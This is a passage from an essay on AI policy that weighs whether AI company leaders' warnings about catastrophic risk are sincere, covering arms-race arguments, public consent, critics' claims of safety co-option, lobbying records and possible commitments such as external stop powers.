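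A third defence is that an adversary would not stop. Chinese developers are only months behind, so if American companies stopped alone, the world would still face the dangers of very powerful AI, an authoritarian government might control it, and the US government would have less influence over how carefully anyone built it. Häggström replies that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. This is a good reply when the danger is loss of control, which would hurt China too. It is weaker when the concern is ordinary military power, which China could gain from AI without any catastrophe, and it doesn't hold if Chinese leaders think the risk is small.

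These defences would be easier to accept if the companies had no choice. In September 2026, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The newspaper describes several obstacles: Chinese competition, the fear of antitrust claims, and plans by OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public within a year. Only the share sales are the companies' own choice, although they might reply that they need the money to keep up.

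People may feel trapped partly because they believe nobody can stop the technology. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey in which researchers who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. The survey doesn't show whether this belief leads people to favour speed or helps them justify it. Häggström quotes Altman as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The heads of the largest developers are partly predicting their own decisions when they call a technology inevitable.

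### Whether those at risk have agreed

Häggström writes that Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. He contrasts Altman with a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump the gap in a lifting bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and the driver gives them the chance to do so.

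Häggström asks for democratic consent to AI, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough about it to decide. He concedes that the medical rule of getting each patient's informed consent can't apply directly to AI, because if every person had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected millions of people.

Few American voters in 2024 chose a candidate because of AI risk, and people in other countries, who make up more than 95% of those exposed, had no vote. The election of a president who opposes a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the public consented to the risk, though a defender of the companies could cite it. A serious argument for the companies is that delay also harms people without their consent, such as patients waiting for a cure. But those patients would be among the dead if the worst warnings came true, and nobody has asked them which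 risk they prefer.

The objection is strongest against the defences based on benefits and on safer developers, because good intentions don't entitle a private company to risk other people's lives. It is weaker against the argument about an adversary, because governments do take risks on their citizens' behalf in war without asking each of them. But governments can cite an election as their authority to do so, and AI companies cannot.

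### Critics who say the talk itself is useful to the industry

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of extinction to weaken the safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk, while the public's representatives decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both, and have greatly loosened the meaning of established terms such as "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

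Starr worked during a real nuclear arms race, so competition with an enemy does not have to lower standards. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy ranks delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which strongly supports what Khlaaf and Myers West had written about arms race talk.

Khlaaf and Myers West's case against talk of extinction is weaker. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is roughly a 1% chance of death a year for everyone, about 100 times Starr's limit. Applying his standard to Hubinger's estimate would require much stricter rules. Khlaaf and Myers West consider such estimates speculative, but the estimates support lower standards only when someone adds that a particular country or company must develop the technology first.

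Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, that AI companies draw attention to future disasters so that politicians forget about discrimination and deepfakes. Tobacco companies, by contrast, fought regulation by casting doubt on the harm their products did. He notes that Musk signed the call for a pause in 2023 but did not pause, and that the European Commission's president repeated the extinction warning that September and later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

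Kayser-Bril infers the motive from these events and cites no internal documents. The order of events can also be read as a sign that the extinction warnings, if they were meant to keep regulators away, worked badly. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no special duties for general-purpose models, but the final law imposes such duties on the companies that had issued the warnings.

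Others suspect the companies want rules that would burden smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told TVW that the greatest danger was centralised control of AI. Meta had its own interest in this debate, because strict rules would have threatened its open-weight models.

Lobbying records support part of the critics' case. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself "a high-risk system", according to documents Time published in June 2023. By then Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed specifically at catastrophic harm. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic judged after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

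These records suggest that some developers who warn of disaster don't want enforceable rules against it, and campaign donations suggest the same. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group founded in 2025 that opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. The records are poor evidence that companies exaggerated the danger to get favourable laws, since OpenAI played down its model's risk in private and fought a law about catastrophes.

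### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could help create one. If a government announces that it must win, its rivals have a reason to hurry and to distrust offers of cooperation, even if nobody was racing before. Something similar happened with missiles in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build hundreds.

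Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in 2021 that military AI was not an arms race by the usual measure, which is abnormally fast growth in military spending on both sides. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, less than 1% of its budget. He still feared that countries would cut safety tests to deploy AI sooner, which they can do without spending more.

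His argument about spending no longer fits the United States well. The Pentagon's $54 billion request for its autonomous warfare group in 2027 is more than ten times the 2020 estimate, although much of the money would pay for drones rather than AI, and it has not yet been approved. "Arms race" now describes stated American plans fairly well, but there is too little public evidence about China's spending to say whether the term also fits China.

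### Which actions would show sincerity

A chief executive can gain by warning of AI risk or by reassuring investors about it. Even sincere statements can be unreliable, since people can come to believe what suits them. People who find the risk intolerable tend to leave AI companies or never join, so those who remain are likely to be more comfortable with it than researchers in general.

Like Coxon's, some other warnings were awkward for the speaker or the speaker's company. In the week he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, Paul Christiano said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, Ghaffary reports. According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, investors sold shares after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell theirs. The three may not have expected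 that reaction, but if their calls were purely a sales pitch, the timing was strange.

Anthropic's six-week delay and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms are the clearest sacrifices a company has made so far, and neither limited its rivals. Developers could go further by giving an outside body the power to stop a training run, or by buying insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. Either step would require them to give up money or control even if no disaster happened.

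Leaders who say that only their rivals prevent them from slowing down could back a law that takes effect only when all the major developers, including foreign ones, come under the same limit. Such a law would not put them at a disadvantage to their rivals, so a company that lobbied against it would need a better explanation than competition.
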